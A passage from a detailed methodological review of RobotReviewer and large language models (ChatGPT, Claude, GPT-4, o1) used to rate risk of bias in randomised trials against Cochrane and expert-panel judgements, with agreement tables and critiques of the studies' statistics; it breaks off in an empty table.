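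- Hirt, Meichlinger and colleagues (2021), in *Agreement in Risk of Bias Assessment Between RobotReviewer and Human Reviewers*, took the published ratings of 190 trials from 23 Cochrane reviews on nursing. Missing ratings left between 109 and 180 trials per domain.
- Tian, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the automatic risk of bias assessment on randomized controlled trials*, had two groups independently rate 1,955 trials, followed by two rounds of checking.

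The table gives κ between RobotReviewer and the human ratings.

| RoB 1 item | Gates and colleagues | Armijo-Olivo and colleagues | Hirt and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Allocation concealment | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
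| Incomplete outcome data | 0.14 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Selective reporting | 0.02 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

In all four studies, agreement was moderate or slightly better on sequence generation and poor on the blinding of outcome assessors. Separate human teams have reached agreement of about 0.41 to 0.53 on the second item using all three ratings. Agreement on the other two items varied too much to give a typical figure for either. Tian's reference standard was the most carefully checked of the four, but agreement with it on allocation concealment was the lowest, so careless human ratings don't fully explain the program's errors.

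The κ of −0.06 for blinding of participants is out of line with the other studies. An earlier conference abstract by the same team, *How is the agreement between machine and humans?*, gives +0.06, but either value means almost no agreement beyond chance. The abstract also gives a κ of −0.01 for the overall rating, so RobotReviewer could agree well with reviewers about how a trial was randomised and still be useless for deciding whether the whole trial was at low risk.

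In the nursing study, RobotReviewer's ratings for blinding of outcome assessors often differed from Cochrane's. The program flagged only 48% of the trials that Cochrane had rated high or unclear risk for this item. When it rated a trial low risk, Cochrane agreed a quarter of the time. Cochrane had rated about 22% of all the trials low risk, so a low rating from the program carried almost no information. Hirt and colleagues report the 48% as specificity because they define sensitivity as the share of low-risk trials that the program recognised, the reverse of the usual definition for a tool that flags problems.

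Blinding of participants in the same study shows the opposite problem, where high overall agreement hid a weakness. The program agreed with Cochrane on 87% of trials, but nearly all the trials were at high or unclear risk, and it recognised only 44% of the few at low risk.

Armijo-Olivo and colleagues also found that 72.6% of the program's supporting quotations for the blinding of participants were irrelevant, as were 70.4% for the blinding of outcome assessors and 54.3% for allocation concealment. These figures seem to contradict the developers' own test because the two studies counted different things. The developers counted a trial as a success if the best of three sentences was relevant, so the other two could be irrelevant without lowering the score. A participant in a later user study said that perhaps one suggestion in three was relevant.

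Errors on single trials matter less when a researcher wants averages over a whole literature, because random errors partly cancel out in a large sample. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* used RobotReviewer to follow trial quality from 1966 to 2018. It cites average agreement of 65% between the program and human raters, compared with 79% between humans. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, however. If trial authors described their methods more fully over those decades, the program could record an improvement even where conduct stayed the same, because it reads only their descriptions.

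### What the two-way rating hides

RobotReviewer combined "high" and "unclear" risk of bias into one rating. A trial that allocated patients by the day of the week, a known flaw, therefore got the same rating as a trial whose report said only that patients were "randomised" and which may have had no flaw. A reviewer would treat the two differently, for instance by asking the second trial's investigators how they allocated patients. In a 2019 study, separating "high" from "unclear" was one of the most frequent requests from users who commented on the program.

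Merging "unclear" and "high" into one rating can also make raw agreement look much better without changing anyone's judgement of a trial. In the 2014 panel study of physical therapy trials, the panel and Cochrane's authors agreed on at most 67 of 108 overall ratings. With the two ratings merged, they would have agreed on at least 96, because both groups rated very few trials "low".

The two-way rating doesn't remove the most common human disagreement on sequence generation, which is between "low" and "unclear". The rating still depends on how much one assumes when a report is vague. RobotReviewer learned an average of many Cochrane teams' judgments about this, which no single team necessarily follows.

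### Stated facts and judgements

RobotReviewer did best where trialists tend to report the relevant fact in a standard phrase, such as "computer-generated sequence", "sealed opaque envelopes" or "double-blind". A program that only checks for words can learn these phrases from thousands of examples.

To assess the risk of bias from missing outcome data, a reviewer has to compare how many people entered each group with how many the trialists analysed, then judge whether the reasons for leaving could have affected the result. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that a list of words isn't enough even for the numerical comparison. They later left this domain and selective reporting out of the version they offered to users.

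Whether outcome assessors were blinded can vary by outcome within a single trial. A technician who doesn't know the treatment may read the blood tests, while patients who do know it report their own pain. RobotReviewer gave one rating per report, and most of the Cochrane ratings it learned from also didn't separate outcomes. A later version added a neural network, but assessor blinding remained a weak point in the independent evaluations.

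Some of the program's poor scores are partly due to the reference standard. Reviewers often disagree about missing data, so the program is trained on contradictory examples and scored against unreliable ratings. But disagreement can't be the main reason for the poor score on blinding of outcome assessors. In the developers' test, the second reviews matched the first on 83.2% of those ratings, close to the figure for sequence generation, while the program scored 61.5%.

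### Reviewers working with the program

The developers intended RobotReviewer to make suggestions that a person would check. *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 41 volunteers, most of them experienced reviewers. Each person assessed four trial reports on the four domains that the program still covered. For two of the reports, chosen at random, the form already contained the program's ratings and highlighted text, which the reviewer could change.

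Average time per report fell 8%, from 824 seconds to 755. After adjusting for how fast each person worked, the researchers estimated a reduction of 25% (95% confidence interval 8% to 38%). Reviewers kept 301 of the program's 328 ratings (91%) and left 62% of the highlighted passages unchanged.

Reviewers saw each suggestion before deciding, so the 91% doesn't measure accuracy. They changed only 7 of the 82 ratings on the blinding of outcome assessors. Yet Hirt and colleagues found that the program agreed on that item for only half of the trials when the reviewers hadn't seen its ratings. The two studies used different trials, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that seeing the ratings influenced reviewers. Soboczenski and colleagues argue that reviewers remained engaged, since they still spent over 12 minutes on each report and edited more than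 a third of the highlights. However, a reviewer can edit a highlight without reconsidering the rating.

*Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* (Jardim, Rose and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of RobotReviewer in two ongoing reviews at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. Six reviewers assessed 26 trials while able to see RobotReviewer's ratings. They accepted 133 of the 160 ratings (83%), while the final consensus matched the individual human ratings 81% of the time. The researchers concluded that the program was as accurate as any one reviewer.

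That conclusion is stronger than the design allows. The program had only two ratings to choose from and the reviewers had three, so a change from unclear to high could count as a correction to a reviewer but not to the program. Neither project leader wanted a group of trials rated without the program, so the study had no independent human ratings and could not measure time saved. The errors still followed the familiar pattern, with 13 of the 27 corrections to the program concerning the blinding of outcome assessors, the item on which reviewers corrected each other least.

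The Norwegian reviewers liked the program as an addition but didn't want it to replace one of the two people. Less experienced reviewers used the highlighted text to navigate a report, while experienced ones found the irrelevant passages distracting. Several also valued the discussions two people have when they disagree, which a single reviewer checking a program's output would lose.

The largest test of assisted reviewing took place in Covidence, an online platform for producing systematic reviews. In *The effect of incorporating RobotReviewer suggestions into risk-of-bias assessments conducted within Covidence*, Arno, Elliott and colleagues planned to compare trials in which one of two reviewers saw RobotReviewer's suggestions with trials in which neither did. In the study reported in *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022), every trial instead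 had one assisted reviewer, chosen at random from the two. Fifteen review teams joined and seven finished, covering 145 studies.

Reviewers assisted by RobotReviewer gave accurate ratings 88.8% of the time and unassisted reviewers 90.2%, a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.3 to 6.5). This met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority, which required the data to rule out a loss larger than a limit fixed in advance. It doesn't establish that the two methods are equally accurate, because the interval includes a loss of nine points, which would matter to many reviewers. Assistance saved an estimated 1.4 minutes per assessment, but the interval ran from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost.

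These studies support using RobotReviewer as an aid to a person who can overrule it, but not using its ratings alone. Training a language model with those ratings as a reward signal would mean using them unchecked, because a training run might require many thousands of ratings and nobody could check each one.

### Why it did not carry over to RoB 2

Hirt and colleagues and Jardim and colleagues both point out that RobotReviewer could not handle RoB 2. Relabeling its output would not have solved this, because "unclear" in the original risk-of-bias tool means something different from "some concerns" in RoB 2, and RobotReviewer had never learned to separate "unclear" from "high".

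RobotReviewer also rated whole reports, while RoB 2 rates single results. A program that had learned to associate unblinded treatment with high risk would tend to rate an unblinded trial as high risk for every outcome, even one such as death that RoB 2 would rate as low risk in the measurement domain.

Retraining RobotReviewer would have required a large new collection of RoB 2 assessments, each tied to a specified result and preferably with answers to the signalling questions. Cochrane's older ratings contained none of this. General language models have since replaced RobotReviewer in most new research, because researchers can put the RoB 2 questions in a prompt without first collecting thousands of rated trials. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a system that uses such a model to extend RobotReviewer's work to RoB 2.

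## The Lanzhou University studies, which found high accuracy against expert panels

In *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Lai, Ge and colleagues (2024) gave two general language models, ChatGPT and Claude, a prompt containing the rules of a risk-of-bias tool. The team, based mainly at Lanzhou University in China, had the models rate 30 trials in autumn 2023 and compared the ratings with the consensus of three experts. ChatGPT matched the experts on 84.5% of ratings and Claude on 89.5%. A team with some of the same members then tested Claude on RoB 2, and its score differed by about nine percentage points depending on which of two sets of human ratings it was compared with.

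### A tool and prompt with less room for judgement

The team used a modified version of Cochrane's original tool, the *Tool to Assess Risk of Bias in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2021), from the CLARITY Group at McMaster University. Five of its ten items separately cover the blinding of patients, healthcare providers, data collectors, outcome assessors and data analysts. The others cover sequence generation, allocation concealment, missing outcome data, selective reporting and other problems. Reviewers choose from four answers, from "definitely yes" (low risk) to "definitely no" (high risk). There is no "unclear" option, so a reviewer who can't tell must still choose an answer on the low-risk or high-risk side.

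The prompt specified which way the model should lean in its ratings. The three experts set the prompt's criteria, a researcher drafted it, and the team tried it on five trials. Computer scientists then helped revise it until the output consistently matched the experts' ratings. Lai and colleagues don't state whether those five trials were among the 30 in the test.

*Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2024), a blog post, reproduces what appears to be the full prompt. It casts the model as a professional reviewer, tells it to rely only on reported facts, and gives rules for each item, including these:

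- If the trial report doesn't explain how the trialists generated the random sequence, answer "probably no", even if it mentions randomisation.
- If it contains nothing about allocation concealment, answer "probably no".
- If more than 90% of participants completed the trial, generally answer "definitely yes" on missing data. Between 80% and 90%, consider "probably yes", and below 80%, "definitely no".
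- Don't answer "probably no" on selective reporting just because the protocol is unavailable.

The prompt ends by repeating the first rule and telling the model to check its answers.

These rules settle several questions that Cochrane teams often disagree on, such as what to assume when patients are described only as "randomised". They also make the task easier than the one the tool's designers set. The CLARITY form has no percentage cut-offs for missing data. In its examples, reviewers compare the proportion of missing outcomes with how often the outcome occurred. Under the prompt's cut-offs, a trial missing a tenth of its outcomes would count as low risk, however many of the missing patients had died. A model and an expert who apply the same cut-off will agree on that rating even if the missing deaths biased the trial's result.

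### Accuracy on 30 trials

Lai and colleagues drew ten trials at random from each of three reviews, on red meat, drugs for type 2 diabetes and drugs for insomnia. Each model rated every trial twice for its primary outcome. The researchers scored both "yes" answers as low risk and both "no" answers as high risk, so their high-risk class mixed known flaws with poor reporting, as RobotReviewer's had.

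Each cell in the table gives ChatGPT's figure and then Claude's. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flagged trials that the experts also rated high risk, and it is low if either is low. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how accurate an appraiser would be if it gave every trial the more common rating.

| Item | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Same rating for every trial |
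|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 56.7%, 80.0% | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.91 | 0.57, 0.82 | 63% |
| Allocation concealment | 70.0%, 83.3% | 0.71, 0.85 | 0.58, 0.75 | 0.78, 0.89 | 80% |
| Blinding (range over five items) | 91.7–96.7%, 90.0–98.3% | 0.93–1.00, 0.88–1.00 | 0.89–0.97, 0.91–0.97 | 0.91–0.98, 0.88–0.98 | 53–60% |
| Missing outcome data | 78.3%, 83.3% | 0.17, 0.42 | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.24, 0.50 | 80% |
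| Selective reporting | 83.3%, 90.0% | not calculable, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.90 | not calculable, 0.25 | about 100% |
| Other problems | 90.0%, 93.3% | 0.00, 0.25 | 0.96, 0.98 | not calculable, 0.33 | 93% |

Both models were good at assessing blinding, which makes up five of the ten items. The ratings on these five items tend to match, because a double-blind drug trial is usually at low risk on most of them and an open diet trial at high risk. A model that correctly identifies whether a trial was double-blind can therefore get up to five ratings right. On the other five items, average accuracy was 75.7% for ChatGPT and 86.0% for Claude.

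The high scores on the last three items are weak evidence that the models can find problems, because the sample contained few. Rating every trial low risk would have scored about 91% on average across these items, compared with 84% for ChatGPT and 89% for Claude. For missing data, the experts rated six of the 30 trials high risk. Each model assessed every trial twice, so it had 12 chances to flag a high-risk trial. ChatGPT did so twice and Claude five times, even though the prompt included a numerical rule.

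Lai and colleagues report an overall sensitivity of 0.82 and specificity of 0.96 for ChatGPT, and 0.90 and 0.97 for Claude. Adding up the ratings behind the table across all items gives lower figures, about 0.77 and 0.88 for ChatGPT and 0.85 and 0.93 for Claude, so the researchers presumably averaged in some other way.

In 89 of the 155 wrong ratings (57%), the model described the evidence correctly but chose the wrong rating. In 30 of the 38 errors on sequence generation, the model noted that the trial report gave no details but still answered "probably yes", breaking a rule that appears twice in the prompt. Lai and colleagues suspect that the word "random" in the trial report made the models more likely to judge the risk as low. Cochrane's guidance for RoB 2 allows reviewers to answer "probably yes" without these details for a large trial from an experienced unit, so a more lenient panel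 might have accepted some of these answers.

The researchers argue that a person could catch most errors by reading the models' reasons and comparing their answers, since only five ratings were wrong in both runs of both models. That would still take a lot of checking, because all four ratings agreed for only 13 of the 30 trials on sequence generation and 14 on allocation concealment.

### Consistency and speed

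ChatGPT's two runs gave the same rating 84.0% of the time and Claude's 87.3%. Lai and colleagues report that κ between runs was above 0.5 for every item, and above 0.80 for seven of ChatGPT's ten items and eight of Claude's.

These κ values appear too high. On sequence generation, ChatGPT's two runs agreed on 60% of trials, and 36.7% of its ratings were high risk. Two runs that assigned ratings at random in that proportion would agree on about 54% of trials (0.367² + 0.633²), which makes κ about 0.14, but the published value is 0.54. The other published values are consistent with the same error, a chance agreement only a quarter of the correct size, which would result if the researchers divided by 60² (the number of assessments squared) instead of 30² (the number of trials squared). The usual formula, assuming that both runs flagged the same number of trials, gives a κ of about 0.67 or higher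 for the blinding items and no more than 0.60 for any other item. For "other problems", κ is about zero despite 93% raw agreement.

An assessment took ChatGPT 77 seconds on average and Claude 53. Part of the difference may come from ChatGPT's shorter text limit, which forced the researchers to paste each article in several pieces.

### RoB 2 against two reference standards

Huang, Lai and colleagues then tested Claude 2 with RoB 2 on 30 trials in a pilot study, *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Controlled Trials using RoB2*. The model matched three experts on 69.7% of ratings, and the κ between its two runs was 0.44.

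In the main study, *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) randomly selected 46 trials from the 1,399 covered by 86 Cochrane reviews that had used RoB 2. Half came from reviews of the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and half from reviews of the effect of adhering to it. Three reviewers who hadn't seen the trials before rated each one and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers used six trials to develop the prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each of the other 40 twice.

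The table compares Claude's ratings with Cochrane's and with the team's. The second column gives the agreement between Cochrane and the team. For the last column, the researchers ignored Claude's domain ratings and applied RoB 2's algorithm to Claude's answers to the signalling questions.

| RoB 2 rating | Team and Cochrane | Claude and Cochrane | Claude and team | Claude's answers with the algorithm, and team |
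|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | 80% | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Deviations (assignment) | 85% | 57.5% | 65% | 67.5% |
| Deviations (adhering) | 95% | 50% | 55% | 95% |
| Missing outcome data | 85% | 70% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 67.5% | 67.5% | 76.3% | 85% |
| Selection of the reported result | 77.5% | 73.8% | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Overall (assignment) | 85% | 57.5% | 65% | 65% |
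| Overall (adhering) | 100% | 70% | 70% | 90% |

Huang and colleagues report average accuracy of 65.2% against Cochrane's ratings and 74.2% against those of their own reviewers. These averages cover the first six rows of the table and leave out both overall ratings. They also differ slightly from the table, where those rows average 65.6% and 76.5%. With either set of averages, the same model output scored 9 to 11 points higher against the researchers' own ratings than against Cochrane's.

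Huang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to different policies in the two human groups. Some Cochrane teams assumed that an experienced trial network had randomised properly even when the report omitted the details. The Lanzhou reviewers used only the main text, without appendices or protocols, because the model had only that text. This restriction probably helps explain the 20-point difference on selection of the reported result, a domain that depends on the protocol.

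In the measurement domain, the Lanzhou team and Cochrane disagreed on 13 of 40 trials, and the published totals imply that in 12 of them Cochrane chose "low" and the team chose "some concerns". The main disagreement was over outcomes that unblinded patients reported themselves in trials with blinded assessors. Some Cochrane teams answered that knowing the treatment couldn't have influenced the result, while the Lanzhou team's rule was to answer that it could.

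Policy differences don't explain all of Claude's errors, however. The Lanzhou reviewers also differed from Cochrane, but they matched its ratings 82% of the time on average across the six rows, compared with 66% for Claude.

### Signalling questions and the algorithm

Claude gave the same answer as the team's reviewers on 83.2% of the signalling questions. Cochrane reviews often don't publish these answers, so this figure can't be checked against them. It also excludes two questions about deviations from the assigned treatment, on which Claude did badly, because only one usable human answer remained for them after the researchers removed "not applicable". Claude also scored below 70% on two questions about whether outcome data were missing because of their true values, which are among the harder judgements in RoB 2.

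Huang and colleagues suggest that 83.2% may equal or exceed human reliability, but they compare a raw percentage with Minozzi's κ of 0.16. Their own three reviewers had a κ of 0.57.

Claude sometimes answered the questions correctly but then chose a domain rating that didn't follow from its answers, often "some concerns". Putting the answers through the algorithm in a spreadsheet fixed this and raised its accuracy on deviations in the adhering trials from 55% to 95%. This is an easy and sensible improvement, but an appraiser that rated all 20 of those trials high risk would also have scored 95%, because the team had rated 19 of them high risk.

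The algorithm also widened the gap between the two standards. Across the six rows, it raised average accuracy by about 8.5 points against the team's standard, to 85%, and by about 5.4 points against Cochrane's, to 71%. Nearly two-thirds of the gain therefore carried over to the outside standard.

Claude took 1.9 minutes per trial, compared with 31.5 for a human reviewer. Its two runs agreed 85.2% of the time on average, but less than 70% of the time on the overall rating for the assignment trials.

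### Small samples and reference standards made in-house

Both studies are small. Lai and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 81.5% to 87.3% for ChatGPT, which is about what 600 independent ratings would produce. The true uncertainty is larger because the 600 ratings came from ten items on 30 trials, each rated twice, and so were not independent. In the RoB 2 study, the 65% for overall ratings of assignment trials is based on 20 trials, with a rough interval of 44% to 86%. The 20 adhering trials came from only four Cochrane reviews, mostly on asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

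The 2024 study also lacked an independent reference standard. The three experts who made the standard had also set the prompt's criteria and co-written the insomnia review that supplied ten of the trials. Lai belonged to all three parts of the working group (the experts, the computer scientists and the research team). The high scores therefore mainly show that ChatGPT and Claude could apply one group's written rules to the text that the group had read, though this overlap does not mean that the experts favoured the models. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that neither the models nor the experts used appendices or registration records. Huang and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by leaving the trials used for the prompt out of the evaluation and adding Cochrane's ratings as a second standard.

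Neither study seems to have prompted a published exchange with critics. The journal's *Correction* (2025) to the RoB 2 paper changed only its title.

Later studies have reused the approach. *Language models for data extraction and risk of bias assessment* (2025) reports accuracy of at least 95% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Moonshot-v1-128k, and at least 97% when people worked with them. *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* applied a similar design to 30 non-randomised studies, with a structured prompt, two runs and three experts. Three models had overall accuracies of 80.8% to 83.3%, but on the selection of study populations Moonshot had a sensitivity of 0.92 and ChatGPT-4o only 0.55. Taneri (2025), in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the prompt for RoB 2 and tested ChatGPT-4o against Cochrane's published ratings of 84 trials. The model matched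 the overall rating for 59% of them.

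## ChatGPT and Claude 2 against published reviewers' judgements

Lai and colleagues in Lanzhou wrote their own prompt and, for their highest scores, their own reference standard. Other researchers used ratings that reviewers had already published, mostly in Cochrane reviews, so the people who set the standard had no part in the test. The models did much worse in these tests: Claude 2 matched Cochrane's overall RoB 2 rating for 41% of trials, while the Lanzhou team had found agreement of 84.5% and 89.5% across the items of a simpler tool. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced these models with stronger ones, so the figures don't measure current systems, but the difficulties in interpreting them also apply to newer tests.

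### GPT-4 and Claude 2 on RoB 2

In autumn 2023, Pitre and colleagues had GPT-4 apply RoB 2 to 157 trials from 34 Cochrane reviews. They compared a minimal prompt, one with extensive instructions, and one they had optimised for the best ratings. With all three, the model also received the full RoB 2 guidance, the trial report, and any protocol or registration. Weighted κ for the overall rating was 0.11 with the minimal prompt, 0.16 with the extensive one and 0.17 with the optimised one, so the extra instructions made little difference. With the optimised prompt, agreement was lowest for deviations from intended interventions (κ 0.11) and highest for missing outcome data (κ 0.29).

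GPT-4 rated most trials "some concerns" and few low or high risk, whereas Cochrane's reviewers rated 45 low, 75 some concerns and 37 high. It sometimes missed what a technical phrase implied. One trial had randomised patients through an "interactive web-response system", which suggests that a central computer allocated patients and that recruiters couldn't foresee the allocations. GPT-4 rated the trial "some concerns" because the report didn't explicitly mention concealment. ChatGPT tended to make the opposite error in the Lanzhou test, often inferring a proper method from the word "random".

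Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tested Claude 2 in February 2024 on 100 trials from 78 Cochrane reviews, which kept any one team's habits from dominating the standard. They suspected that Claude's training data included some of these reviews, so they explained the rules of RoB 2 in their prompts without naming the tool, to make the model less likely to reproduce a published rating. They used a separate prompt for each domain, ran each prompt three times and took the most frequent rating.

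The table's fourth column gives the agreement an appraiser would reach by giving every trial Cochrane's most common rating. The fifth shows how many trials Claude rated above "low", out of those that Cochrane rated "some concerns" or "high". Both columns follow from the published counts and rates.

| RoB 2 rating | Agreement | Weighted κ | Same rating for every trial | Problem trials flagged | High-risk ratings (Claude, Cochrane) |
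|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | 65% | 0.11 | 69% | 5 of 31 | 0, 5 |
| Deviations from intended interventions | 63% | 0.12 | 68% | 10 of 32 | 0, 6 |
| Missing outcome data | 70% | 0.31 | 88% | 9 of 12 | 2, 7 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 71% | 0.15 | 79% | 7 of 21 | 1, 6 |
| Selection of the reported result | 58% | 0.10 | 66% | 15 of 34 | 1, 4 |
| Overall | 41% | 0.22 | 42% | 43 of 64 | 4, 22 |

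In every row, Claude matched Cochrane less often than giving every trial the same rating would have. The overall κ of 0.22 looks better mainly because it gives partial credit for near misses. Claude and Cochrane gave the same overall rating to 41 trials, and chance would produce about 39 matches, so the unweighted κ is only about 0.04. The published value is consistent with a weighting in which confusing low with high counts four times as much as a one-step error. Claude confused low with high only four times, partly because it rated 57 trials "some concerns", which is at most one step from any other rating.

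Eisele-Metzger and colleagues point out that Claude's 0.22 is higher than the 0.16 that Minozzi's four human raters reached with RoB 2. But Claude's figure includes credit for near misses, while the human figure is a Fleiss' κ, which normally does not. Without that credit, Claude would score well below the human raters.

Claude's most serious weakness was that it rarely rated a trial high risk. It gave that rating to four trials, only one of which was among the 22 that Cochrane had rated high. It was clearly stricter than Cochrane only on missing data, where it rated 30 trials above "low" and Cochrane rated 12 above "low".

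The researchers rechecked the trial reports for the 18 domain ratings where either Claude or Cochrane had said low and the other high. Claude had given the low rating in 16 of them. The researchers agreed with Cochrane in six cases, would have chosen "some concerns" in the other 12, and never agreed with Claude. In a trial of telephone health coaching, for example, Claude put the missing data below 5% and rated the risk low, but the trial had quality-of-life data for only 217 of 289 patients (75%) in the coaching group.

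In a second example, Cochrane and Claude were both wrong. Two research assistants had enrolled participants and assigned them to treatment or a waiting list, and they may have been able to foresee the next assignment. Cochrane rated the randomisation high risk and Claude rated it low. The researchers agreed that the trial hadn't concealed the allocation, but the groups were similar at the start, and RoB 2's algorithm gives "some concerns" in that case.

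Changing the prompt or the model made little difference. Asking Claude 2 to reason step by step gave 42% overall agreement and a κ of 0.28. A much shorter prompt raised agreement to 47% but lowered κ to 0.19. The newer Claude 3 Opus, given the step-by-step prompt, reached 45% agreement and a κ of 0.19. Claude 2's three runs gave differing ratings for 32 of the 100 trials. The researchers had assumed a κ of 0.7 when planning the size of their study.

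Claude had less information than the Cochrane reviewers, which probably explains some of the disagreement. It received the main article and a compressed version of the protocol or registry entry, but no supplementary material or other papers on the same trial. Missing information can't explain its errors on the coaching trial, because the figures it got wrong were in the trial's report.

### ChatGPT-4o in a test planned in advance

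Rose and colleagues set out their main measure and analyses in a protocol, *Using a large language model (ChatGPT) to assess risk of bias*, before they tested ChatGPT-4o in February 2025, so they could not pick the most flattering comparison afterwards. They drew one trial from each of 100 Cochrane reviews, used 25 to develop a prompt and kept 75 for the test. All 75 reviews had used RoB 1. They gave the model only the methods section of each trial report, because ChatGPT could take only about 3,000 words when they wrote the protocol.

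ChatGPT matched Cochrane's overall rating for 38 of the 75 trials, or 50.7% (95% confidence interval 39.3% to 62.0%), with an unweighted κ of 0.22. Rose and colleagues conclude that this agreement is well above that between some human reviewers but below the highest human figures. Their conclusion holds even without the doubtful 16% at the bottom of their human range. ChatGPT's κ, weighted or unweighted, falls between the two that Armijo-Olivo found for overall RoB 1 ratings, which were 0.02 between the panel and Cochrane and 0.55 within the panel.

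ChatGPT's errors were mostly too lenient. Of the 53 trials that Cochrane had rated high risk, ChatGPT rated 28 high, 13 unclear and 12 low. Cochrane agreed with 28 of ChatGPT's 30 high ratings but only seven of its 24 low ratings, so a high rating from ChatGPT was a much better guide to Cochrane's judgement than a low one. Restricting ChatGPT to the methods sections may be partly responsible for the leniency, because trialists usually report in the results section how many patients dropped out.

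For the risk of bias from randomisation, ChatGPT agreed with Cochrane on 78.7% of trials (κ = 0.54). The percentage is close to the 81% Bertizzolo found between Cochrane teams on sequence generation, but the κ is a little below the 0.62 to 0.69 that separate human teams have reached. Rose and colleagues suggest that randomisation needs less subjective judgement than the other domains. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may have memorised the Cochrane reviews, which state the randomisation ratings clearly but don't always give an overall one.

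The same prompt had matched Cochrane's judgement on randomisation for only 56% of the 25 development trials, and its overall rating for 40%. A prompt normally does best on the trials that researchers used to choose it, so the improvement on the test trials shows how much results can vary in samples this small. A second run on the 75 test trials gave the same overall rating as the first for 74.7% of them.

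Rose and colleagues also estimate how much work ChatGPT could save by replacing one of two reviewers, with a person settling each disagreement. With 51% agreement, people would make 1.49 assessments per trial, compared with 2.19 for two human reviewers who agree 81% of the time. But the calculation counts only labour. A program that assigned ratings at random would also save work by this measure, and whenever it repeated the reviewer's mistake, nobody would reassess the trial.

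### ChatGPT-4o and one large exercise review

Taneri gave ChatGPT-4o a series of prompts based on the RoB 2 signalling questions, then had it check its own ratings. The weighted κ for the overall rating was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.66), the highest in this group of studies. However, 60 of the 84 trials came from a single Cochrane review of exercise for Parkinson's disease, so the result mostly measures agreement with one team on one subject. The test also had no second researcher to catch errors.

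Agreement by domain was uneven:

| RoB 2 domain | Agreement | Weighted κ |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | 73% | 0.57 |
| Deviations from intended interventions | 44% | 0.21 |
| Missing outcome data | 51% | 0.22 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 58% | 0.59 |
| Selection of the reported result | 42% | 0.20 |

Of the 28 trials that Cochrane had rated high risk for missing data, ChatGPT rated only three as high and 13 as low. The κ of 0.59 for outcome measurement also makes the agreement look better than it was. ChatGPT matched Cochrane on one of the 34 trials that Cochrane had rated "some concerns" in that domain, and rated 22 of the others low and 11 high.

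Taneri reports that ChatGPT detected high-risk trials with a sensitivity of 53%, but the published table of ratings implies 78%. Cochrane rated 27 trials high risk overall, and ChatGPT flagged 21 of them. It also flagged 19 others, so 21 of its 40 high-risk ratings (53%) agreed with Cochrane's. The paper seems to have swapped sensitivity with predictive value (the share of flagged trials that are high risk). On the corrected figures, ChatGPT found most of the high-risk trials but gave many false positives, with a specificity of 67%.

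The next table compares the overall ratings from three of the studies using the same statistics, calculated from their published counts. The weighted κ uses the scheme that reproduces the values reported in the Claude 2 and Taneri papers.

| | Claude 2 (Eisele-Metzger and colleagues) | ChatGPT-4o (Rose and colleagues) | ChatGPT-4o (Taneri) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | RoB 2 | RoB 1 | RoB 2 |
| Trials | 100 | 75 | 84 |
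| Agreement | 41.0% | 50.7% | 59.5% |
| Same rating for every trial | 42.0% | 70.7% | 61.9% |
| Unweighted κ | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Weighted κ | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| High-risk trials flagged | 1 of 22 | 28 of 53 | 21 of 27 |

None of the models had higher raw agreement with the reviewers than a fixed answer would, but the positive κ values show that the ChatGPT-4o ratings carried some information. The choice between weighted and unweighted κ matters as much as the choice of model, since Claude 2's weighted κ equals the unweighted κ from Rose's study.

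The direction of the errors also varied. Claude 2 and Rose's ChatGPT-4o were too lenient, while Taneri's was too harsh. Much of that harshness came from judgements about deviations from intended interventions, where ChatGPT rated 20 trials high risk and Cochrane rated only three. People in an exercise trial know whether they are exercising, and reviewers often disagree about how much that matters. But the subject of the trials can't fully explain the harshness, because Carrer, Pozzati and colleagues (2025) tested the same model with RoB 2 on 150 trials of exercise for chronic low back pain and found that it tended to underestimate bias, with a κ of 0.14. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3, a later OpenAI model, was harsher than human reviewers. A developer therefore can't correct for leniency once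 and assume the correction will suit the next model or prompt.

### The Kuitunen and Descamps letters

Kuitunen, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Risk of Bias Assessments*, had the model rate 100 trials with RoB 2 using a single prompt. They compared its ratings with those in recent meta-analyses from leading medical journals. Agreement was slight for the overall rating and for randomisation, and poor or absent for the other domains. Some of the same researchers, including Nyrhi, tested newer models in 2026.

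In *Variability and Advancements in ChatGPT Risk of Bias Assessments*, Descamps, Resche‐Rigon and colleagues (2025) reran the test on the same trials. They used ChatGPT-4o again, OpenAI's o1 model, and a commercial framework that runs ChatGPT-4o on the full text in several steps. Each table cell gives raw agreement, then Fleiss' κ.

| RoB 2 rating | ChatGPT-4o, original | ChatGPT-4o, rerun | ChatGPT-4o in the framework | o1 |
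|---|---|---|---|---|
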